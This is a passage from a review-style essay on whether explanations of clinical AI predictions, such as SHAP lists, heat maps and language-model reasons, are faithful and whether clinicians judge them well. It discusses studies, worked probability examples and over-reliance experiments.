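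Ratings have the same weakness. Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026), in *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, trained models on data from 233 patients to classify whether their diabetes was in remission. Five clinicians from one institution then rated the SHAP explanations on seven items. The highest mean score, 4.60, was for how well the leading factors fitted clinical experience. Those factors included HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. But the study defined remission partly as an HbA1c below 6.5%, and current HbA1c was one of the inputs. Algeffari and colleagues warn that the importance of such factors may be "quasi-tautological".

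The lowest mean score, 3.60, was for the clarity of the plot that summarises SHAP values across patients. One endocrinologist warned that clinicians without training in data science might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. There were only five raters, so a one-point change in one clinician's score would change the mean by 0.2.

The person describing an explanation can also make it sound more sensible than it is. For one patient in this study, an HbA1c of 5.5% lowered the estimated chance of remission, which is odd because 5.5% is well below the study's own limit. Algeffari and colleagues call the reading "persisting hyperglycemia", which makes an attribution that needed checking sound clinically familiar.

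### Asking experts for their own view

A stricter approach is to ask experts what they believe and measure how well their answers agree with the explanations. Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) did this in *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, a study of an inherited disease that thickens the heart muscle. They used records from 2,318 patients in Florence to train six models, each of which predicted one measure of the heart's condition ten years ahead. They then used SHAP to explain the models and turned the explanations into 32 statements about which factors would raise or lower each measure. Thirteen experts with an average of 16 years' experience marked the statements true or false.

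| Predicted measure | Average agreement with the explanation | Model's error | Average expert's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of symptoms | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| Left ventricle's diameter when full | 0.52 | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| Share of blood pumped out per beat | 0.49 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Left atrium's volume | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Left ventricle's diameter after contraction | 0.47 | 0.50 | 1.02 |
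| Left atrium's diameter | 0.36 | 1.70 | 1.69 |

(The errors come from a separate task in which the experts predicted the changes for ten patients on a seven-point scale.)

At least half of the 13 experts agreed with 17 of the 32 statements, when 16 would be expected if they had all tossed coins. But the experts were not guessing, because 11 of them agreed on the accuracy of some statements and only one or two accepted others. They shared firm opinions, which went against the explanations almost as often as they supported them.

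Pičulin and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the disagreement: the explanation may be wrong, it may reflect a relationship that doctors have not yet noticed, or the questions may have been too far from normal practice for the experts to answer well. The wording of the statements may be a fourth. One example was that the current diameter of the left atrium "will cause a decrease" in that diameter. SHAP describes only what moved the prediction, not what causes the atrium to change, so an expert could correctly mark the statement false even if the explanation was perfectly faithful to the model.

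The experts' beliefs were also an uncertain standard. Their predictions were worse than the model's for five of the six measures. For the left ventricle's diameter after contraction, the model's error was about half theirs, yet on average they agreed with less than half of its explanation. Pičulin and colleagues point out that agreement was lowest for the one measure that the experts predicted better than the model. However, the experts' advantage on that measure was only 0.01 points across ten patients, which is too small to support any conclusion.

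Kobayashi, Takamizawa and colleagues (2023), in *Can Physician Judgment Enhance Model Trustworthiness?*, compared rankings. Their transformer used MRI scans and 18 items of clinical information to estimate whether rectal cancer had spread to the pelvic lymph nodes. (Surgery then gave the answer, so the task is closer to diagnosis than to forecasting.) A radiologist, a colorectal surgeon and a radiation oncologist agreed on a ranking of the 18 items by relevance. The team ranked the same items for each patient with a method that combines attention weights and gradients, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

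ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings, and n is the number of items. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Across 100 test patients, the correlation averaged 0.11 and ranged from −0.49 to 0.65. At that average, an item's positions in the two rankings typically differ by about 6.9 places, compared with 7.3 for a random order.

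The three experts also examined maps of where the model's attention fell on the scans. It fell mainly on the lymph node area, where a doctor would look, in only 18% of test patients. It was spread about equally between that area and others in 44%, and was mostly elsewhere in 38%.

The correlation is low partly because the experts gave one ranking for all patients, while the model's ranking could change with each patient. A doctor who considers tumour markers moderately important in general might rank them first for a patient whose level is extremely high, and a good explanation should rank them first too.

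The study's most useful result is that the model was not right more often when its explanation matched the experts' view. The correlation between agreement and correctness was −0.03 for the clinical items and 0.03 for the scans. This suggests that doctors cannot use a sensible explanation as a sign of a reliable estimate.

Kobayashi and colleagues then compared two ways of estimating how likely each prediction was to be wrong. One used only how much the model's output varied when they shifted or flipped the scan, and the other also used the experts' agreement with the explanation. The correlation between estimated uncertainty and correctness was −0.30 without the agreement scores and −0.28 with them, so adding them did not help. The model was right for only 60% of the test patients. Agreement might be more informative for a better model, but doctors most need a warning sign when a model is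 often wrong.

### Comparing the explanation with what happened next

The Princess Alexandra Hospital's system records which vital sign sets off each red flag, so Brankovic and colleagues could compare these triggers with the top factors for correctly predicted flags. Most researchers have no such record. If several flags followed within eight hours, the team used the first. They counted a match only if the top factor was the triggering vital sign or a summary of it, such as its minimum, average or slope.

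The researchers tested SHAP on boosted trees, and both SHAP and Deep Taylor Decomposition on a neural network. The last column below is the match rate divided by the share of alerts left after removing those whose leading factors were administrative. Its values agree with the 75% to 80% that the researchers report.

| Model and method | Match rate, all correct alerts | Led by an administrative factor | Match rate among the rest |
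|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, SHAP | 48% | 37% | 76% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 69% | 13% | 79% |
| Neural network, Deep Taylor | 73% | 2.7% | 75% |

(In the paper's discussion, the share for the boosted trees is 40% instead of 37%, which would raise their final figure to 80%.)

The boosted trees trail by up to 25 points in the first column of results, but the gap disappears when administrative factors are excluded. The benchmark therefore mostly measured how often administrative factors such as length of stay ranked first. Those mismatches don't show that SHAP was unfaithful, because the trees may have relied on length of stay.

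SHAP and Deep Taylor both explain the same neural network, yet SHAP put an administrative factor first in 13% of alerts and Deep Taylor in 2.7%. Deep Taylor has the higher overall match rate, but this could be because it understates the network's use of length of stay. The benchmark can't show whether it does. To find out, someone would have to change the length of stay in the records behind those alerts and run the network again.

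Timing can also produce a mismatch. A patient's breathing may quicken several hours before falling blood pressure sets off the flag. If the model detected the decline through breathing, a faithful explanation would name breathing, but the benchmark would count that explanation as wrong.

A match doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. The number of times a vital sign was measured also counted as a summary of that vital sign, so an explanation that ranked the number of oxygen readings first would match a red flag triggered by low oxygen saturation. That number partly reflects how worried the staff were. The match rates also need a comparison with guessing. If oxygen saturation triggered half of all red flags, a list that always put it first would match half the time without using the model.

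The benchmark leaves out false alarms, which have no trigger to compare with. An explanation that exposed the model's mistake would help a doctor most in these cases.

Brankovic and colleagues also report that the methods agreed on the top factor for 84% of ward patients, but on the top two for only 20% and the top three for under 3%. Administrative factors ranked first in 37% of one method's lists and 2.7% of another's, which is hard to reconcile with the 84% unless that figure partly measures agreement between repeated runs of the same method. For readmission, agreement on the top factor was 55%. That task had no benchmark because nothing in the records identified the cause of a readmission.

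The team later judged its results more harshly. In 2023 it described a match rate of 75% to 80% as clinically relevant and the explanations as potentially reliable. The journal version, *Benchmarking the most popular XAI used for explaining clinical predictive models* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2024), reports a range of 0.47 to 0.8 and concludes that the explanations are not trustworthy enough to guide treatment, though they may help developers find faults. Nobody has established what match rate would be good enough, so researchers can draw either conclusion from similar figures.

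### Faithful or flattering

Faithfulness and plausibility can combine in four ways.

| | Plausible to a clinician | Implausible to a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | An early warning score is high mainly because of fast breathing, and the explanation puts fast breathing first. | A model that predicts new cases of high blood pressure relies on blood pressure drugs, and the explanation lists them. |
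| Unfaithful | Invented example: a ward model relies on how often staff took readings, but the explanation names low oxygen saturation. | Invented example: a ward model relies on low oxygen saturation, but the explanation names the patient's height. |

Clinicians can judge whether an explanation is medically plausible, but not whether it reflects the model's reasoning. If an explanation lists "low oxygen saturation" for a breathless patient, a panel will give it the same rating whether the model used the saturation value or the number of readings, because the panel bases its rating only on the listed features and the patient.

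Clinicians' approval can even be evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a model makes 100 correct alerts and relies mainly on a vital sign in 63 of them and on length of stay in 37, the proportions that SHAP gave for the boosted trees. A panel rejects any explanation that lists length of stay first, so it approves a faithful method's explanations for only 63 alerts. A second method does not use the model and names whichever vital sign is furthest from normal. The panel approves its explanations for all 100 alerts and would therefore choose it over the faithful method. Of the 163 explanations approved across both methods, only 63 (39%) would come from the faithful one, as would all 37 that were rejected.

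Interviews suggest that clinicians judge explanations largely by how well the explanations fit their own thinking. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. They showed the clinicians two cases in which the tool had correctly predicted deterioration, each with explanations from two methods. In one case, the top factor from one method matched the recorded trigger, while none of the three factors from the other method did.

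The conflict did not bother the clinicians much as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 linked their trust to agreement with their own view of the patient. One doctor preferred a method because "it fits with my ground truth". In machine learning, ground truth means the known correct answer, but this doctor used it to mean their own opinion.

This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to visit a patient. If the alert is correct, the doctor will examine the patient and find out what is wrong, whatever is on the list. However, the interviews covered only correct alerts, and on a ward nobody knows at the time which alerts are correct. Trials of clinicians' decisions are needed to show what happens when a plausible list accompanies a wrong estimate.

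Clinicians also differ over what counts as plausible. The clinical collaborators on the 2023 benchmark accepted length of stay and the number of recorded vital signs as sensible predictors, because they reflect a long illness or closer monitoring. In the interviews, a senior nurse said that staff already knew that longer stays brought more complications, so including the factor added little. Both views can be right, because length of stay can be a good reason for a model to raise its estimate even if nurses learn nothing new from seeing it.

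### What clinicians catch and metrics miss

The argument for clinician validation is that a faithful explanation can reveal a bad model's flaws, but someone has to recognise them. An explanation that accurately reported the model's reliance on a data error would get a perfect score on a fidelity metric, because the metric doesn't measure whether the relationships a model uses make medical sense.

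In *Predicting disease onset from electronic health records for population health management*, Grout, Gupta and colleagues (2024), most of them at the consultancy Accenture, used American health records to train neural networks that predicted several conditions up to three years ahead. The model for high blood pressure was meant for people who did not yet have it. But SHAP gave high values to some blood pressure drugs, apparently because some patients were already being treated but had no diagnosis code in their records. The team had tried to exclude such patients but missed some because of alternative spellings, coding errors and missing links between drug names and categories.

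After consulting clinicians, they removed these patients and retrained the model. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, the chance that the model ranks a future case above a non-case, fell from 0.924 to 0.922. This small fall was consistent with the model having used the drugs as a shortcut. The case shows that explanations can expose a fault. It is weaker evidence that clinicians can detect one, because the paper does not report whether a clinician or a developer noticed the drugs first.

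Grout and colleagues' model for heart attacks ranked a fall risk assessment highly. They suggest that the assessment may have stood in for old age and frailty. A doctor can see that a hospital assessing every patient for falls would get different estimates from one assessing only the frail, even if their patients were equally healthy. Doctors could object to the asthma model on similar grounds.

Clinicians are less likely to notice a fault when the input involved makes medical sense. Doctors expect HbA1c to matter in diabetes, so its high rating in the remission study did not reveal that it partly measured the outcome. A kidney model that relies on creatinine measured at the time of diagnosis has the same problem. To find these faults, clinicians have to ask when and why staff recorded each input, as well as whether it is medically relevant.

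An objection from a clinician also needs a test of faithfulness before anyone acts on it. A faithful explanation that looks wrong to a clinician points to a problem in the model or the data, or to a real pattern that doctors don't yet know about. If the explanation is unfaithful, the model may be sound, and removing the input the clinician objected to could make it worse. Clinicians judge whether an explanation makes medical sense, while fidelity metrics measure how well it matches the model, so a good result from one cannot replace the other.

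### How rarely and how thinly it is done

Mesinovic and Zhu, in *Clinical XAI*, a 2026 review of 97 studies published between 2019 and 2024, sort evaluations of explanations into five kinds:

- Alignment with knowledge: whether the explanation agrees with established medicine.
- Expert review: what clinicians think when they examine it.
- Decision impact: whether it changes the accuracy, speed or confidence of their decisions.
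- Workflow integration: whether staff use it in practice, and what happens to outcomes.
- Patient-facing assessment: how explanations work for patients.

Only a minority of the studies reported validation involving clinicians, and those that did were inconsistent in reporting how far the raters agreed and whether results differed between patient groups. Mesinovic and Zhu propose alignment with knowledge plus expert review as the minimum standard, followed by tests of decisions and then of use in care. The minimum would improve on current practice, but both parts measure plausibility, so the flattering method in the example above would pass easily.

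The kidney disease literature offers even less evidence. Suleiman and colleagues found that only 16 of the 169 studies used an explicit explanation or interpretation method. Seven of these used SHAP, two of them with LIME. None of the 16 comprehensively validated the explanations with clinicians. Two other studies compared a model's performance with that of clinicians or experts, but neither included an explanation method. The review searched a single database, so it may have missed some work. In sepsis, where explanations are common, the 2026 review found that most explanations described a model's overall behaviour rather than its estimate for a single patient, and few studies showed how the explanations would change what clinicians do.

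When researchers do consult clinicians, the panels are small. Brankovic and colleagues discussed the clinical implications of their 2023 results with one specialist. The diabetes study had five raters, and the rectal cancer study had three experts who agreed on a joint answer, which hides any disagreement among them. The cardiomyopathy study had a larger panel of 13, but even there, eight experts agreeing with a statement is weak evidence of a shared view, because 13 coin tosses would produce eight or more heads 29% of the time.

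Adding more experts would measure plausibility more precisely, but it would not show whether the model used the factors on the list.

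## What happens when clinicians judge a prediction by its explanation?

A doctor who receives an alert on a ward has to decide whether to believe it, and may reason that the prediction is probably right if the listed factors look sound. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, one clinician saw a SHAP chart that ranked NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as the most important factor. "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance," the clinician said. Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was.

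Many clinicians want explanations to help them judge predictions. HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* wanted to know why the system had flagged a patient as high risk before deciding whether to act. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a survey of acute care staff in which 79% agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights.

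### How much a sound-looking explanation is worth

Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and 800 are correct. A doctor finds the explanation sound for 90% of the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones.

| | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation looks sound | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| Explanation looks odd | 80 | 40 | 67% |

Before reading the explanation, the doctor should be 80% confident in a prediction. A sound-looking explanation raises this only to 82%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

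odds after = odds before × P(sound | correct) / P(sound | wrong) = 4 × 0.90 / 0.80 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 equal a probability of about 82%. The explanation hardly changes the odds because the ratio of 0.90 to 0.80 is close to 1. Besides knowing that 90% of explanations of correct predictions look sound, the doctor needs to know how often explanations of wrong predictions do.

An odd-looking explanation is stronger evidence, but the prediction is still more likely to be right than wrong. A doctor who accepted every prediction with a sound explanation and reversed the rest would be right 760 times (720 + 40), compared with 800 times for a doctor who accepted every prediction without reading the explanations.

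The next table changes only the share of wrong predictions whose explanations look sound.

| Wrong predictions that look sound | Confidence after a sound explanation | Confidence after an odd one | Accuracy if the doctor reverses the odd ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 80% | 74% |
| 80% | 82% | 67% | 76% |
| 60% | 86% | 50% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 33% | 88% |

In this example, judging predictions by their explanations improves accuracy only if fewer than 60% of the wrong predictions have explanations that look sound. Making the explanations of correct predictions look better achieves little. If the explanations of all the correct predictions and 80% of the wrong ones looked sound, seeing a sound-looking explanation would raise confidence in a prediction only to 83%.

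Deterioration alerts can be correct much less often. Suppose only 20% are correct, and the listed factors still look sensible for 90% of correct alerts and 80% of false ones. Seeing a sensible list then raises the probability that an alert is correct from 20% to only 22%, so the alert is still probably false.

An explanation is informative only if it looks different when the model is wrong. This can happen when the cause of the error is among the inputs. If a loose probe produces a false reading, an explanation that lists low oxygen saturation first will look odd for a patient who is breathing comfortably. But many errors don't show up in the explanation. Two patients may have identical records, including low blood pressure and fast breathing, and one may collapse while the other recovers. The model gives both the same risk, and an explanation method without random sampling gives both the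 same list. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* warns that the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions may overlap, and recommends comparing their frequency, average and spread across the two groups of predictions.

In Kobayashi and colleagues' rectal cancer study, experts' agreement with the explanation had almost no correlation with whether the model was right, so their agreement was uninformative. A doctor also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If low oxygen saturation had already worried the doctor, seeing it listed in the explanation adds little.

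### A biased model whose explanations pointed to the bias

In a randomised experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians could recognise a bad model from its explanations. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read cases of acute respiratory failure that included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

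Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with a model's estimates. A standard model produced the estimates for three of the six cases, and a deliberately biased model produced the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the estimates and 226 to also see heat maps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used most. According to The Hospitalist, they measured accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the number of assessments.

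| | Change from baseline, in points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No model (baseline) | | 73.0% |
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | 75.9% |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 77.4% |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | 61.7% |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | 63.9% |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not (this figure differs from the table because of rounding). The difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points), so the explanations may have slightly reduced accuracy or recovered more than half of the loss. Even at the upper end of the interval, clinicians would have been less accurate than they were without AI.

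The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers had trained it to predict age, then presented its output to clinicians as an estimate for pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs and features such as bone density, which is lower in old age. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

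Unfaithful explanations alone therefore can't account for the failure. The heat maps did point to irrelevant features, but clinicians had to notice this, understand that it undermined the estimate and then change their diagnosis. Jabbour suggests that part of the difficulty is understanding what an explanation means. The worked example depends on whether an explanation looks odd to the doctor reading it, so a clue the doctor misses doesn't improve their judgement.

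The experiment concerned images and diseases that were already present, so its figures do not transfer directly to risk models built from patient records. A SHAP list names the input, so "Age, +30 points" might have exposed this bias more clearly than a heat map, which shows only a location, such as a coloured patch over a bone. But age is a real risk factor for many illnesses, and a doctor could easily accept it at the top of a list. Clinicians using risk models still have to recognise faulty reasons, and this may be harder on a ward, where they have no scan to check the estimate against.

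### Doctors' trust when faithfulness is known

In most experiments, nobody knows how faithful each explanation is. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, avoided this problem by inventing the explanations. They showed 22 doctors and 22 computer science students X-rays of pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and told them that every model was 97% accurate. Each explanation highlighted either a medically relevant area or an irrelevant one, and came with a faithfulness score that was either very high (such as 0.95) or very low (such as 0.05). The participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend).

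| Change to the explanation | Held constant | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant | High faithfulness | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| Relevant area instead of irrelevant | Low faithfulness | +1.11 | 0 |
| High faithfulness instead of low | Relevant area | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| High faithfulness instead of low | Irrelevant area | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Only the doctors' first two results were significant after correction for multiple tests. Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on alignment with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence for the claim about experts is much better. On the X-rays, neither factor had a significant effect on the students. The support for the claim about laypeople comes mainly from a butterfly task in which the doctors were the laypeople, and only one of the two comparisons in that task was significant.

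Doctors had good reason to care about the highlighted area when the explanation was faithful, because a model that relies on the wrong area deserves suspicion. When the faithfulness score was 0.05, though, the highlighted area gave them almost no information about the model. Moving it should have had little effect on their trust, but it changed their rating by 1.11 points.

These doctors saw a faithfulness score and were given an introduction to what it meant, whereas the Brisbane ward display had no such score.

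The study has limits besides its size. Participants rated the models but didn't use them to diagnose patients, and real explanations seldom differ as sharply as the invented ones. The doctors' +0.82 for faithfulness also narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold, so they may have given the faithfulness score some weight when the highlighted area was relevant.

### Acceptance, satisfaction and correctness

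Researchers often measure whether explanations make clinicians more willing to follow a model. A common measure is the weight of advice, which Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define as:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

If a doctor first puts a patient's risk at 20%, sees a model's estimate of 60% and settles on 50%, the weight is (20 − 50) / (20 − 60) = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the model, and 1 means the doctor adopted its estimate. The formula doesn't include the true answer, so moving towards a bad estimate scores as highly as moving towards a good one.

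A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* used this measure to compare three displays: the model's result alone, the result with SHAP values, and the result with SHAP values and a clinical interpretation. At every level of seniority, the average weight of advice was lowest for the first display and highest for the third.

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
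| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The increase was significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. Scores on a standard 0-to-100 usability questionnaire rose from 60 to 69 and then 73. Clinicians also reported more satisfaction with the explanations and more trust.

Satisfaction and acceptance did not always rise together. In surgical departments, average satisfaction rose from 18 with the result alone to 31 with the clinical interpretation, but the weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which was not significant. In emergency departments, where satisfaction rose by a similar amount, the weight almost doubled, from 0.43 to 0.83. Neither outcome measures whether the final decisions were right. A clinical interpretation puts SHAP values into familiar medical language, which could help doctors spot a faulty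 estimate or make them more easily persuaded by it.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence and accuracy separately. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first without help, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with doses set by a panel of three endocrinologists.

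| | No help | Recommended dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Clinicians made significantly fewer errors with the explained system than with no help, but not significantly fewer than with the recommended dose alone. The benefit was mostly among junior clinicians. Senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy hardly changed. Everyone saw the explanations in the last round, at least a week after the previous one, so part of the improvement may have come from practice on the same cases.

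The explanations in this study were unusually likely to look sound, because He and colleagues had adjusted them to fit medical knowledge. Their method looked for attributions that matched the insulin model's output, but penalized any that broke medical rules. Three experts reviewed the results and helped refine the rules until the explanations agreed with medical common sense. The overlap between the factors experts chose and the explanation's top ten factors rose from 58.6% to 80.6%.

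One patient's lunchtime insulin had been cut from 6 to 3 units the day before, and blood glucose after lunch had risen. The original explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The adjusted explanation showed it raising the dose, but the insulin model itself had not changed. If the model really did respond the wrong way, the adjusted explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed.

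Such rules apply whether or not the recommended dose is right, so they can also make explanations of wrong doses look sound. In the worked example, a sound-looking explanation would then be less informative, even though clinicians would be happier with it.

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations in ten cases, without telling the clinicians. They kept the model's recommended dose but shuffled the contributions among the inputs. The system's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians. The content of an explanation can therefore change how clinicians respond to the same recommendation. Because the score wasn't based on accuracy alone, the reversal doesn't show how much worse the clinicians' doses became.

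### Over-reliance and under-reliance

A doctor can make two kinds of mistake with a model's advice. Nicolson and colleagues define them by comparing the model's error with the clinician's own error before seeing the advice:

- Over-reliance: the clinician moves towards the model's estimate when it is worse than the clinician's own.
- Under-reliance: the clinician does not move towards the model's estimate when it is better.

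Reliance is appropriate in the remaining cases. This definition depends on whether changing the estimate was justified, so a clinician who adjusts it in the right direction but overshoots can still be relying appropriately, even if the final estimate is no more accurate.

In the study, ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and then with an explanation as well. The model compares parts of an image with parts of its training images and shows the closest ones, so the explanation is built into the model and is not post-hoc.

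The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw its explanation. The second drop was not statistically significant, nor was the rise in appropriate reliance from 65.8% to 69.2%. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so copying its estimate every time would have given a lower average error than the clinicians achieved at any stage. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance.

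Individual clinicians differed widely from the averages. Explanations reduced two clinicians' errors by 7.1 days each and increased two others' by more than 4 days. One of those whose errors increased said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". Neither experience nor earlier attitudes to AI predicted who would benefit, though with only ten participants the study could have missed a moderate effect of experience. Clinicians who later said the explanations had helped did tend to improve more, but a hospital could not have known their answers in advance.

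A larger experiment shows that explanations can increase over-reliance and still raise average accuracy. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from a language model.

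| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation did best overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when the AI was wrong. If these effects held, the written explanation would be better than the prediction alone only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. A model can exceed that figure on average but fall below it for a particular group of patients, and the explanation would then make decisions for that group worse.

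Doctors responded differently. Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in each image. The plain prediction improved their accuracy most. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe), lead author Orson Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch bad explanations. It may also be partly because the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could have lowered that figure by at most 11.5 points.

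Medical training doesn't always prevent over-reliance, as happened with the biased X-ray models. In a thesis on predicting whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, Orlowska reports that clinicians followed 86% of explained predictions, although only 50% were correct. They therefore followed wrong predictions in at least 36% of all cases. These figures don't show how many predictions the clinicians would have followed without explanations.

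Explanations have also helped experts. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) compared the diagnoses of 76 dermatologists who used an AI's predictions with and without explanations. The dermatologists were significantly more accurate with explanations (P = 0.013), and the gain did not depend on their reported experience. But the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

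Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, found similarly mixed results. Thirteen of the studies they reviewed, each with at least 30 clinicians, tested how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Overall performance still improved in two of those three, so a better average doesn't rule out extra harm when the model is wrong.

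*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), the larger review, found similar results. Of 53 studies that examined explanations or displays of uncertainty, 38 reported benefits for interpretability and accuracy, and 22 found that the format mattered, with some formats increasing mental effort or over-reliance, so at least seven studies must have reported both. Most of the research in both reviews concerns diagnosis, and counting studies gives small experiments the same weight as large ones.

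When clinicians see the advice also matters. Xu and colleagues found that both the public and the physicians did worse on cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before making their own diagnosis. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better overall when they saw the AI's advice first. Both results could hold if early advice makes people more likely to agree with the model, which improves their overall accuracy when the model is usually right but leads to more errors on the cases it gets wrong.

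## Do a language model's written reasons show how it reached its estimate?

A language model is a neural network that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time. Given a patient's notes and a question about risk, it can return an estimate and a paragraph of reasons in ordinary clinical language, which a doctor can understand without knowing what a SHAP value is.

Feature attribution uses a formula to calculate each number from the model. A written reason comes from the same model that made the estimate, but nothing ensures that it describes the computation behind the estimate. The word "obesity" appears in an explanation of high diabetes risk because it is a likely continuation of the text so far. Medical writing links obesity and diabetes so often that the word would be likely even if the patient's weight had not affected the estimate.

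Models often write their reasons before the answer, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The model then uses those reasons as part of its input when it produces the answer, so they can influence the answer, but they may not. Reasons written after the answer cannot have influenced it, though they may still correctly describe what did.

A language model can also write explanations for another model's estimate. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) tries this with a separate model that predicts death in intensive care, and compares the text with SHAP values. Because the language model did not produce the estimate, its text is at best an indirect account of how the estimate was reached.

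### Diabetes risk from clinical notes

REVEAL writes its own reasons and is close to a clinical risk model. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes how it predicts type 2 diabetes in patients not yet diagnosed with it. Llama 3.1-8B, an openly available language model, reads a patient's last two notes and writes ten separate predictions, each with an explanation. A smaller model scores the predictions, and REVEAL takes a majority vote among the highest-scoring ones.

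In one hospital's records, REVEAL ranked a future case above a non-case 58% of the time. The figure was 65% for a small language model that gave no reasons and 72% for a network built on timelines of medical events. The team had trained the small model for this task but had not trained REVEAL's Llama model, so the comparison doesn't show that writing reasons lowers accuracy.

The scoring model's scores don't measure faithfulness, because the model learned to distinguish right predictions from wrong ones. A right prediction with made-up reasons can still get a high score.

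REVEAL predicted diabetes for a 40-year-old woman, and its explanation listed high triglycerides, a raised muscle enzyme, asthma and a cough. The evidence it gave for "Hypertriglyceridemia" was a glucose reading of 106 mg/dL, which doesn't measure triglycerides. A senior endocrinologist called that item inaccurate and rated her risk as low, which matched her records. In the few cases the endocrinologist reviewed, reading the explanations never changed the endocrinologist's original judgement.

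The team also gave Llama prompts that contained only a patient's race, ethnicity or sex. One explanation put diabetes prevalence highest among white Americans, while another put it higher among Black and Hispanic Americans. Llama's explanations about men and women also contradicted each other. A doctor who saw only one of these explanations could not know that the model had also produced the opposite claim.

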